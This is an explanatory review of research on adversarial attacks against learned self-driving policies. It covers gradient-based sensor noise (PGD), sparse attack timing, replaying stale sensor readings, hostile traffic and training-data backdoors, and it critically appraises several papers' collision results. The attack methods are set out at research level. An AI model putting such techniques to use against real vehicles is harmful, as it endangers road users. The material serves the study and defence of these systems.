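# Attacks on Self-Driving Cars through Sensor Noise and Hostile Traffic

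## What is a learned driving policy, and where can it be attacked?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. That software often includes a driving policy, a function learned from data rather than written by hand as rules. The policy turns what the car observes into steering, throttle and braking, or into a planned path for a simpler controller to follow. Companies already use neural networks for parts of this job. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites Tesla's Autopilot and Baidu's robotaxi service, whose Apollo software uses neural networks for both perception and decisions.

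A small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output. This well-documented weakness can make a program mislabel a photograph, or make a self-driving car (the victim car) steer at the wrong angle. The car then has to continue from wherever that angle took it. An attacker can also leave the input unaltered and instead drive in a carefully chosen way just ahead of the victim car. Following a single decision from sensor to wheel helps show why these attacks work and how they differ.

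### One control cycle

A driving policy works in discrete time steps. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, describe the version that most research uses. At each step the software receives an observation, which may bundle camera images with speed and GPS readings, and must return an action: three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. One of their simulated cars did this ten times a second. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the general form of the cycle:

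1. The world is in some state $s_t$, which covers everything that matters to the drive, such as the position and speed of every road user.
2. The sensors and the software behind them turn part of that state into an observation $x_t$.
3. The policy $\pi$ maps the observation to an action $a_t$.
4. The car carries out the action, everyone else moves too, and the world passes into the next state $s_{t+1}$.

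Formally, this set-up is a partially observable Markov decision process, where "partially observable" means that the policy never receives the state itself.

An observation can be a small set of measurements with no images, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018), which uses a racing simulator. The observation there includes the angle between car and track, the car's distance from the track's centre line, its speed along three axes, and 19 range readings that give the distance to the track edge up to 200 metres away.

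After each step the designer's scoring rule pays out a reward, a number that rates what just happened. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add up five terms: speed and progress towards the goal count in the car's favour, while collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane count against it. The discounted return $G$ adds up the rewards of a whole drive and shrinks each one according to how late it comes. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $T$ for the number of steps in the drive:

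$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At ten steps a second and $\gamma=0.99$, a crash ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. At $\gamma=0.9$ it counts less than a hundredth of a percent as much, so training gives almost no credit for braking early. The expected return from a given state is that state's value, and if the first action is also fixed, the expected return is a Q-value.

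### Two ways to learn to drive

In imitation learning, engineers record what human drivers observe and do, then train a network to produce the same action from the same observation. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes these recordings as ordinary labelled data, with the sensor readings as features and the driver's actions as labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their network on about 14 hours of driving. They also gave it a navigation command, such as "turn left at the next intersection", because the same view of a junction can call for different actions.

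Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of demonstrations. The policy tries actions and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more. This takes far more driving. In the same experiments, the car trained for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of continuous driving, which the researchers still considered little by the field's standards.

Driving policies are still trained mainly by imitation, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Competent drivers rarely drift towards a kerb, so their logs contain few examples of recovering from that position. Once the policy strays from what the experts did, it receives observations that were rare in training, makes worse decisions, and strays further. An attacker may therefore need to cause only the first deviation.

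### Modular and end-to-end systems

Engineers can put learned parts in very different places in a car's driving software. In a modular system, perception finds the lanes and other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go, planning picks a path, and control works the steering and pedals to follow it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a small modular system in which a neural network sorts each camera pixel into one of five classes, such as road or moving object. A hand-written planner with five modes, including "hazard-stop", then sets waypoints, and a standard feedback controller steers towards them at about 20 km/h.

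An end-to-end system instead learns the whole mapping from sensor input to driving output as one problem. Guan and colleagues point out that the term has broadened. Early systems went straight from camera image to steering angle, whereas many current ones keep recognisable internal stages, such as an overhead map of the scene, and tune them all together for the final plan. Most now output a path rather than pedal commands, which helps a defender because a separate program can check the path for obstacles before the car follows it.

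Modular systems behave predictably within their limits, but *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that they commonly reduce every moving object to a three-dimensional box, which discards everything else the image held. End-to-end systems keep that information but are hard to interpret. An attacker on a modular car would target the boxes, because a planner that works correctly will still respond to a box for an obstacle that does not exist. Some learned policies handle only the planning stage and take in a list of nearby cars with their positions and speeds. An attacker targets the observations of such a policy by falsifying that list.

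Most published attacks target perception. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) found 21 studies in which an attack on a neural network made the whole vehicle fail, not just the network. Thirteen targeted perception, seven targeted end-to-end models, and one targeted prediction and planning. Researchers probably chose perception as much for convenience as for its weakness, since they already had many attacks on image networks to reuse.

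### Tests and simulators

An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded data and scores its output, usually by how far the proposed path lies from the one the human took. The policy's mistakes don't change the frames that follow. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it observes next. Guan and colleagues call open-loop scoring scalable and easy to reproduce but unable to measure recovery from the policy's own errors. Intermediate tests, such as the NAVSIM benchmark, use real sensor logs but give up full interaction with the traffic. If an attack shifts the steering by two degrees in one frame, only a closed-loop test can show whether the car corrects itself a moment later or hits the barrier. A collision rate, the share of test drives that end in a crash, is therefore meaningful only in closed-loop tests.

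Researchers run nearly all such tests in simulators because they don't want to run them in real traffic. The three common simulators model rather different things.

SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) simulates traffic in which each vehicle follows its own route through a network with lanes, right-of-way rules and traffic lights. It renders no camera images or laser scans, so a policy in SUMO works from numbers such as gaps and speeds. Its crash counts need careful interpretation. According to SUMO's *Safety* documentation, the default car-following model should never let a gap shrink below a minimum of 2.5 metres, and the simulator registers a collision as soon as one does. Unless the experimenter changes this setting, a "collision" can be two cars standing two metres apart. After a collision, the simulator moves the rear car to the next stretch of its route and continues. It checks for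 collisions inside intersections only on request. The default time step is one second, and cars can crash without an attacker if their desired headway (the gap to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed, in seconds) is shorter than the step.

CARLA simulates what a car's sensors would pick up in a city. It draws streets, pedestrians and weather with a game engine and passes the images to the driving software. The 2017 version had two small towns, and cameras were its only true sensors. More recent releases offer more sensors and towns. *CARJAN* (2025) mentions simulated LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six town maps. The simulation of other drivers is limited. In the original release, a basic controller kept them in lane and made them obey lights and speed limits, so a hostile driver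 exists only if an experimenter programs one. Rendered images also differ from real ones, and a policy may react differently to each.

TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) models the vehicle in detail. *MADRaS* (2020) lists mass, rotational inertia, suspension and collisions among the things TORCS models, and Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi (2013), in *Simulated Car Racing Championship*, add traction, aerodynamics and fuel use. Their competition version sends sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time and repeats the driver's last action if no new one arrives. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built CARLA partly because TORCS has no pedestrians, intersections, cross traffic or traffic rules. Withstanding noise in TORCS therefore shows only that a policy can stay on a race track, which is much easier than getting through a junction.

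### Four ways in

The most direct target is the observation. An observation attack adds a step to the control cycle that replaces the true reading $x_t$ with a false one, $x_t'$, before it reaches the policy. The world itself does not change. Schott and colleagues conclude that a false reading does harm only if it changes the policy's decision, so it has no effect when the car would have braked anyway.

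An attacker can alter the observation in two ways. Malicious software between the sensor and the policy can change any value exactly, while an attacker outside the car can interfere with the sensors. Deng and colleagues review experiments in which bright light blinded cameras, ultrasound jammed parking sensors, and forged signals made a LiDAR report objects at the wrong distance. None of these attacks requires access to the car's computers. A printed pattern on the road is a borderline case, because it changes the world but only in a way that matters to a camera. Attacks from outside are less precise, however, and many of the mathematical attacks assume that the attacker can set every input value separately, which someone at the roadside generally cannot do.

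Surrounding traffic is the easiest entry point to reach. An adversarial vehicle is another road user driven in a way chosen to make the victim car fail. The attack requires a car and a public road, but no access to the victim car, whose sensor readings stay accurate throughout. The attacker acts on step 4 of the control cycle, the transition from one state to the next, so the effect lasts. A car that has cut in is still there a second later, whatever the policy decided in between.

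Tampering with training data happens long before the drive. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain unauthorised access to the developer's computers or use an accomplice on the staff. Only three of the 21 studies they cover try this kind of attack. The attacker cannot tamper with the data from the roadside, but never has to touch a car. Deng and colleagues describe how developers train models centrally and send them to vehicles as over-the-air updates, which would carry a planted fault to every car that installs them.

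The last entry point is the commands the policy sends to the actuators. An attacker can amplify or reverse these commands, so the car acts wrongly even when the policy picks the right action. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes malicious hardware in the actuator, which requires access to the inside of the car. An attacker with that access has little need to fool the policy. Experiments of this kind are therefore more useful for testing how well a policy copes with worn brakes or a slow steering motor than for studying a likely crime.

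Attacks differ in what the attacker knows as well as in how the attacker gets in. A white-box attack uses the victim policy's internal parameters to calculate which input changes would move the output most. A black-box attack relies instead on observing how the policy responds to different inputs, or on general knowledge of the hardware. An attack from outside the car can still be white-box. For example, if the designer of a billboard patch had to compute its pattern from the network's parameters, someone without access to them could not have made it. Most of the 21 studies depend on such access. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that only four managed with black-box knowledge of the network. They doubt that the other attacks would work on real roads unless the model leaked or the attacker could build a close substitute.

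### What "stealthy" means

Papers on these attacks often call them stealthy, and the word covers at least four different properties.

Attacks on a driving policy's sensor inputs are usually limited by a perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. The idea comes from image recognition, where people can't see a small enough change, but it suits other sensors less well. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ is under three of the 256 levels in a typical digital image. On a range sensor that reaches 200 metres and reports on the same scale, it allows an error of up to two metres. No person watches the range readings as the car drives, so whether a change is noticed depends on the car's automatic monitoring.

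The attacker may instead interfere only rarely. The attack budget, $\Gamma$, is the largest number of time steps in one drive at which interference may happen. A 30-second drive at ten steps a second has 300 steps, so an attacker with $\Gamma=3$ can interfere at no more than 1% of them. The budget does not limit the size of the interference, so the three false readings could be wildly wrong.

Neither number applies to an adversarial vehicle, because every sensor reading is true. The attack is hard to spot because the driving looks plausible. A witness would put the lane change or firm braking down to impatience. Objects can also pass as ordinary. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a patch that Guo and colleagues disguised as an advertisement on the back of a truck.

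Finally, an attacker can plant a backdoor during training or tuning. A backdoor is a hidden fault that stays inactive until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears. A policy with a backdoor can therefore pass every ordinary road test, but the car may behave in an obviously wrong way when the trigger appears.

Showing that an attack is stealthy in one of these senses does not show that it is stealthy in the others, and a defence that catches one kind of attack may be useless against another. For example, a filter that rejects implausible sensor values will not reject accurate readings of a real car braking.

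### Crash or blockage

An attacker may want to cause a collision or a blockage. For a collision, the car typically has to miss something real. The truck patch, for instance, made the following car fail to detect the truck or judge it to be farther ahead than it was. In a blockage, the car stops or crawls although the road is passable. Yang and colleagues (also in the collection of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues) put a small printed object on the road that the victim car mistook for another vehicle, so it changed lanes or stopped completely. Making a car so cautious that it stops or abandons its trip on a passable road is called semantic denial of service.

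Blockage is easy to overlook in test results. A car that never moves has a collision rate of zero, and the five-part reward in the CARLA experiments has no separate penalty for blocking traffic. The car would still fail the experiments' success measure, which counts a drive only if the car reaches its goal within a time limit. Stopping can also be dangerous. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian while another vehicle is closing in from behind, and a phantom pedestrian would put the victim car in the same danger.

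## How can slight sensor noise make a car crash?

An attacker can greatly change a policy's output by changing each input a tiny amount, if all the changes push the output in the same direction. Ordinary sensor noise almost never does this, because its errors mostly cancel. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear policy, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

### Chosen noise and random noise

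Take a linear policy with inputs $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, no entry of which may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size. To raise the action as far as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative one:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad \pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

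Suppose the policy has 100 inputs, each weighted 0.1, and $\varepsilon=0.02$. An attacker who changes every input by 0.02 in the direction that increases the action adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per input, for a total shift of 0.2. If coin tosses set the signs instead, each input still changes by 0.02, but most of the contributions cancel. The typical total is √100 × 0.002 = 0.02, a tenth of the attacker's shift. Matching the attacker would require all 100 tosses to land the right way, which has about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance. Even reaching half the attacker's shift requires at least 75 of the 100 to land the right way, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries.

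If the action is an acceleration command and a value of 1 means 7.6 m/s², the chosen noise adds about 1.5 m/s². The random noise typically adds or subtracts 0.15 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice.

If all inputs have equal weight, the attacker's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs. Four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 inputs, so the advantage is 168-fold. The advantage is smaller if a few inputs have most of the weight. Still, a policy can pass any number of tests with random sensor noise and then fail against noise of the same size chosen by an attacker.

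A neural network has no single set of weights like this, but it behaves almost linearly for small changes in its input. The gradient can then take the place of the weights, because it gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied this method, which came from image recognition, to policies. The attack takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient.

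Many later attacks on driving policies aim for a particular action and take smaller steps. The attacker picks a harmful target action $a'$, such as full acceleration at a junction, and measures the distance from it with a loss, for example $L(\delta)=(\pi(s+\delta)-a')^2$. Starting from $\delta=0$, the attacker then repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

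Each entry moves by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that brings the action closer to $a'$, and the clip resets any entry that has gone past $\varepsilon$. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step because the network may respond differently at the new point. This procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a white-box attack unless the attacker can get the gradient from a substitute network.

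### How a wrong action becomes a crash

An extra 1.5 m/s² of acceleration for a tenth of a second changes the car's speed by 0.15 m/s, which is harmless. If the attacker keeps it up for two seconds, the car is going 3 m/s too fast and is 3 metres too far ahead. The extra speed remains when the noise stops, so the car gains another 3 metres in the next second unless the policy brakes. Steering errors build up in a similar way. A car at 15 m/s whose heading is wrong by two degrees drifts about half a metre sideways every second.

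The driving policy can normally correct a mistake caused by sensor noise, because it receives a new observation at the next step. To cause a crash, the attacker has to keep interfering with the corrections, push the car into a situation that the policy's training hardly covered, or attack when there isn't time to recover.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step in this model, an adversary carries out an observation attack by choosing a false state from a permitted set near the true one. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. Ordinary models of partial observability assume that sensor errors follow fixed probabilities, while this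 model assumes the error is always the worst one allowed.

"Worst" refers to the whole drive. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up that uses the same framework, defines the optimal adversary as the one that leaves a policy with the lowest possible expected discounted return in every state. Noise that changes the next action the most may do less damage than noise that changes it less but leaves the car badly placed five seconds later. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is itself a sequential decision problem that standard methods can solve. An attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning to train a network to attack the driving policy, as several of the studies below do.

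Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage. Let $D$ be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. The expected return that the policy loses is then at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

The term is squared because errors accumulate. Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ future steps count towards the return, each can go wrong, and each mistake can spoil the steps after it. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor in front of $R_{\max}D$ is 182, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it is about 19,800. However, the formula gives only a loose upper bound. At $\gamma=0.99$ no policy can lose more than $200R_{\max}$ anyway, so the bound adds information only if the noise changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%. A designer can use it for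 reassurance about a very steady policy, but not to predict how often an unsteady one will crash.

Good performance without an attacker doesn't predict good performance under attack either. Zhang and colleagues built a toy world with three states in which the policy that does best without an attacker gets no reward once an attacker mixes up the states the policy observes. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it ignores its observations and so the attacker can't affect it.

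### From video games to driving software

The first experiments used Atari games. Huang and colleagues trained policies for four games with three learning algorithms and perturbed every frame. In many cases, a perturbation of $\varepsilon=0.001$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame as an image file would round the change away. Only an attacker who could alter the network's input directly could make this change.

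Huang and colleagues also allowed large changes to a few pixels, with a limit on the total change. In Pong, the best such perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, which would be equivalent to showing a driving policy a phantom car.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) mapped how a game-playing network's action changed as its input moved along the signed-gradient direction. Small steps were enough to change the action drastically. A game controller has only a few buttons, so a slight change in the network's output scores can switch the action from "up" to "down". Steering and acceleration commands usually change gradually, so noise just strong enough to change a button press may barely turn a wheel.

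In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) used chosen noise to attack two far larger systems, both end-to-end driving systems, in simulation. One, TransFuser, combines camera and LiDAR data. The other, SimLingo, is built around a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Both process images with Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

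Their attack converts a camera frame into the compact code of an image generator, slightly alters that code rather than the pixels, and converts the result back into a picture. The alterations therefore tend to look like natural variation in the scene, not static. Over 50 rounds, the attacker adjusts them to push the Transformer's internal description of the image as far as possible from the original, with extra weight on the lower part of the frame, where the road is. The limit on the size of the alterations applies to the generator's code, so it isn't comparable with an $\varepsilon$ on pixel brightness.

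The closed-loop test used SimLingo on ten routes, with one attacked frame in every ten. Without an attack, the car completed all ten routes. Under attack, it completed 17% of the route on average, left the drivable area at an average rate of 40%, and had 1.5 collisions per route. Its distance from the intended path kept growing, to well over 10 metres, although nine out of ten frames were clean. This is good evidence that errors can persist after the noise that caused them has stopped.

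Plain PGD noise caused more collisions, 2.4 per route, but it was much easier to see. Another attack, which shifted the image's colours, reduced route completion to zero without any collisions, because the car never set off. Zeng and colleagues consider such freezing a lesser threat than steering the car off the road. Their comparison has no control frame that goes through the image generator and back without an attack, so some of the damage could come from the conversion itself.

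The time needed to compute the noise is a serious obstacle to attacking a real car. Each attacked frame took about 6.7 seconds to compute on a high-end graphics card. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers about 200 frames in that time, and attacking just one frame in ten would require new noise every third of a second. A simulator can be paused during each computation, which isn't possible with a moving car. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing the noise in advance or printing it on roadside objects, but the closed-loop test didn't cover either method.

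They call the attack "gray-box" because it needs gradients from the Transformer but not from the planner behind it. They also argue that it is close to black-box, since noise made for one system can work on another. Their open-loop results support this only in part. Noise made on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 47% of the time, slightly less often than plain PGD noise did. Noise made on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser 13% of the time, so using a Transformer doesn't by itself make a system easy to attack.

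### Choosing the moment

Perturbing every observation wastes most of an attacker's effort and gives a monitor more chances to notice the attack. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) therefore introduced an attack budget, $\Gamma$, in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wrote the attack as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for whether to attack at each time step. The attacker chooses the steps and the noise that minimise the victim's reward without exceeding $\Gamma$.

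An exact solution is out of reach, because a game of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible patterns of attack. Lin and colleagues used a shortcut. A policy that strongly prefers one action is probably in a situation where the choice matters, so they measured the gap between its most and least likely actions:

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

The attacker adds noise only when the gap $c(s)$ reaches a threshold. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far from the paddle and noise changes nothing, and large when the ball is about to arrive and a single wrong move loses the point. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the time steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

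Lin and colleagues also devised an "enchanting" attack, which leads the victim to a state the attacker has chosen. A video-prediction network estimates where different sequences of actions would lead, and a planner searches for a sequence that ends near the chosen state. The attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first action, then plans again from the state the victim reaches. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in the other two, where randomly moving enemies made the future hard to predict. Lin and colleagues suggest that the same method could steer a self-driving car into a chosen obstacle, but traffic also has many independently moving road users, so the two harder games are probably the better comparison.

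Seven years later, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) applied the budget to driving in *Less is More*. Thresholds like the one on $c(s)$ need tuning by hand, so they trained a second network to choose when to attack. They tested it in SUMO on an unprotected left turn, where the victim car crosses traffic at an intersection without signals.

The victim policy receives the car's own speed and direction, along with the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of up to six nearby vehicles. Its only output is acceleration or braking, up to 7.6 m/s². Each drive lasts at most 30 steps. At every step, the attack runs as follows:

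1. The attacking network receives the same observation as the victim, the action that the victim is about to take, and the number of interventions left in the budget $\Gamma$.
2. It outputs a switch action, a number between −1 and 1. Zero or above means "attack now".
3. It also outputs a lure action, the acceleration that it wants the victim to choose.
4. If the switch is on, a separate procedure computes noise within $\varepsilon$ that moves the victim's output towards the lure action. The budget falls by one.
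5. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the traffic responds.

The attacking network receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues chose this over the more obvious option, the negative of the victim's own reward, because the victim is rewarded for speed. An attacker trained to minimize that reward could do well merely by slowing the car down.

They also used trajectory clipping, which ends a training drive as soon as the attacker's budget runs out. If the attacker has used up its budget by step 8, its decisions in the other 22 steps have no effect, and training on those steps would outweigh the few samples that matter. The drawback is that a crash two steps after the last intervention earns no reward in training, even though the attack caused it.

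Fan and colleagues tested attacks on three general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and on FNI-RL, a method for safe driving, with 100 drives for each. The ranges below cover noise computed in a single signed-gradient step and in repeated steps.

| Victim policy | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack | Average interventions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% | 2.5–2.7 |
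| SAC | 0% | 88–98% | 2.7–3.4 |
| TD3 | 20% | 90–94% | 2.0–2.1 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 89–94% | 2.8–3.0 |

The headline claim is a collision rate of over 90% within three interventions in most cases, which slightly overstates the results. Five of the eight combinations exceeded 90%, but one of those five needed 3.4 interventions on average. The figure of three is also an average, so some drives took more.

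Timing mattered. An attacker that interfered at every step used 17 to 23 interventions and caused collisions in 79–100% of drives, hardly better than the attacker that intervened sparingly. Larger intervention budgets also made little difference. Attackers trained against FNI-RL with budgets between five and ten all used about three interventions, probably because the car had usually crashed by then.

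The "random attack" in the comparison picked a random target action at each step, then computed noise to produce that action. It caused collisions in 38–76% of drives. The comparison shows that choosing the right target action makes an attack more effective. Because the noise itself was not random, the result does not show how the victims would cope with ordinary sensor errors of the same size.

The collision rate under attack also depended on traffic. It fell to 64–84% in lighter traffic, where a wrong move is less likely to hit another car, and was 88–98% in heavier traffic. But the victims were not strong drivers. They had trained for 12,000 steps, compared with 10 million for the reinforcement learner in the original CARLA experiments, although the CARLA task was much harder. In light traffic, the PPO victim crashed in 32% of drives with no attacker. Fan and colleagues also don't describe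 their collision settings, and SUMO can count a near miss as a crash.

### Is "Less is More" a black-box attack?

Fan and colleagues say that their attacker has access only to the victim's observations and actions, not to its parameters or gradients. This is true of the network that chooses when to attack and the lure action, which learns from those observations and actions and from the crashes that follow. It isn't consistent with the procedure that computes the noise. Both versions of that procedure follow the sign of a gradient, and the paper describes no substitute for the victim's network from which to compute it.

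A black-box version is possible. In one that Huang and colleagues had already demonstrated in 2017, the attacker trains a separate policy for the same task, computes noise against that policy, and uses it on the victim. This worked in most of their games, but the noise did less damage the less the attacker knew about the victim. An attacker could also estimate the gradient by feeding the victim many slightly different inputs and comparing its outputs, but this would take dozens of extra queries within one control step. *Less is More* reports neither approach, so its collision rates are best read as white-box results, and a black-box attacker would probably do worse.

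Fan and colleagues give no value for $\varepsilon$, so it is also unclear how slight the noise was. They report a test in which the attacker replaced the victim's action directly instead of adding noise. This caused collisions in 94–100% of drives, little more than the noise did, so the noise must have given the attacker nearly full control of the accelerator and brake. That is surprising for a policy with so few inputs. With about 26 equally weighted inputs, chosen noise is only five times as effective as random noise, compared with 168 times for the video frames. Either these policies were unusually sensitive or the permitted noise was not very small.

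### Learning from earlier attacks

An attacker that can intervene only a few times is hard to train. At first it intervenes at useless moments, almost never causes a crash, and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) addressed this in *Sharpening the Spear* by giving the attacker examples to follow.

The researchers ran attackers trained with the method of *Less is More*, kept the drives that ended in a crash, and trained an "expert" by imitation on 250,000 samples. They then trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning, as before, but penalized it for deviating from what the expert would do. The penalty shrank as the attacker's results improved, so a mediocre expert could help at the start without holding the attacker back later.

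This time the paper gives the size of the noise and the procedure that computes it from the victim's policy. The procedure runs 50 signed-gradient steps with $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1. If the policy receives distances on a scale where 200 metres equals 1, $\varepsilon=0.05$ permits an error of 10 metres in the distance to every nearby car. At an intersection, an error that large can make it look as if there is a safe gap when there is none.

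The main comparison used $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a budget of four, with five training runs per method. It included the left turn and merging onto a main road from a ramp. Without an attack, the victims crashed in 0–2% of drives.

| Victim and manoeuvre | Collisions, attacker without expert | Collisions, attacker with expert |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 55% | 64% |
| PPO, merging | 83% | 83% |
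| SAC, left turn | 72% | 81% |
| SAC, merging | 70% | 70% |
| TD3, left turn | 39% | 81% |
| TD3, merging | 66% | 56% |

The expert raised the collision rate by about eight percentage points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from the left turn against TD3. Without that case, the average gain is under two points. Part of the improvement in the left turn was greater consistency, since results varied widely between training runs without the expert and hardly at all with it. When merging against TD3, the attacker did worse with the expert than without it.

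Without the expert, the attacker is close to the one in *Less is More* (2024). With a budget of four, it caused collisions in 39–83% of drives, well short of the earlier paper's rates above 90%. Fan and colleagues used better-behaved victims in the newer study and may have used a different $\varepsilon$, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, rates above 90% seem to depend on the set-up. Even the lower rates are very high for a car that almost never crashes without an attack.

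### Old readings in place of noise

In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) describe an attack they call the Split Temporal Adversary, which uses no noise. It replaces one sensor's current reading with the same sensor's reading from ten steps earlier. Every value that reaches the policy is a real sensor reading, so a filter that looks for implausible values finds none, even though the combination of readings is false.

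Driving software normally pairs a camera frame with a speed reading if their timestamps are close enough. It checks only the timestamps, so an attacker who controls them or delays the messages can make it pair readings from different moments. At ten steps a second, a ten-step delay makes the camera image one second old. A car at 30 km/h covers about 8 metres in that time, and a vehicle ahead may have started to brake.

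The harm depends on how much has changed during the delay, so old data matters far more in the middle of a turn than in a stationary queue, where it barely matters. At each step, the attacking network therefore decides whether to attack and whether to delay the front camera image or a set of numbers that contains the car's speed and planned waypoints. Xiong and Chang kept the trajectory clipping of *Less is More* but fixed its drawback by continuing the training drive for a while if the budget runs out without a crash, so that a delayed crash still counts.

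This attack needs no gradients, so its black-box claim is better supported, but it still assumes a lot of access. The attacker has to store sensor data inside the car and swap it in real time. The attacking network also receives the action that the victim would have taken on the true data, so the policy has to run on both the real observation and the altered one. The network trained for 800,000 steps against a fixed victim, which in practice requires a copy of the policy. Whether anyone could get such access to a real vehicle is a separate question from whether the policy would fail.

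The attack was allowed 30 interventions in a drive of at most 50 steps, compared with about three in *Less is More*. Xiong and Chang tested it in one CARLA town with dense traffic and clear weather, using 250 drives for each figure. DARRL, the third victim below, is their reconstruction of a policy designed to withstand worst-case observation noise.

| Condition | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
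| No attack | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Random delays to one input | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Random delays to both inputs | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| PGD noise at learned moments | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Split Temporal Adversary | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

Against PPO, the delays caused more than twice as many collisions as the PGD noise, with about 24 interventions per drive compared with 29 for the noise. Against SAC, the gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Against DARRL, the PGD noise was much more effective than the delays. Random delays to a single input had almost no effect, so these policies can tolerate an occasional stale reading, but they fail when an attacker chooses the stale readings.

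*Less is More*, *Sharpening the Spear* and the Split Temporal Adversary all come from one research group at Beijing Jiaotong University. Xiaolin Chang is an author of all three, and Fan and Lei wrote the first two with her and others. All three papers use a PPO-trained attacker with a fixed budget and some form of trajectory clipping, so they are not three independent confirmations. Zeng and colleagues, at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, found that intermittent interference can ruin a whole drive. This separately supports the general idea, but not the Beijing group's collision rates.

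In the most striking result in the Split Temporal Adversary paper, a driving policy built on a vision-language model crashed in 62% of drives under the attack. It crashed in 2% without an attack, 0–2% under random delays and 2% under PGD noise. The attacker delayed only camera images in this test, so it could not choose between sensors. It also intervened about 27 times per drive, compared with 30 for the random delays. Its choice of moments would therefore have to explain nearly the whole difference between 2% and 62%, in drives where both attackers interfered more than half the time. That is possible if the outcome depends on a few seconds, but the gap is large enough that another group needs to check it. Xiong and Chang tested only one policy of this type and leave others to future work.

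## Do sensor attacks work on whole driving systems and real roads?

To add chosen noise or delay readings, an attacker must be able to change the sensor data inside the car. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, consider such attacks very difficult at present, because cameras in a car normally send their images over cables and the attacker would have to tamper with the hardware. They still take the attacks seriously because hackers have already broken into cars remotely.

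Even with write access, an attacker may fool the neural network without changing how the car drives. The network is only one part of a driving agent, the complete program that turns sensor data into steering and pedal commands. Other parts, such as controllers and hand-written rules, can correct the network's mistakes.

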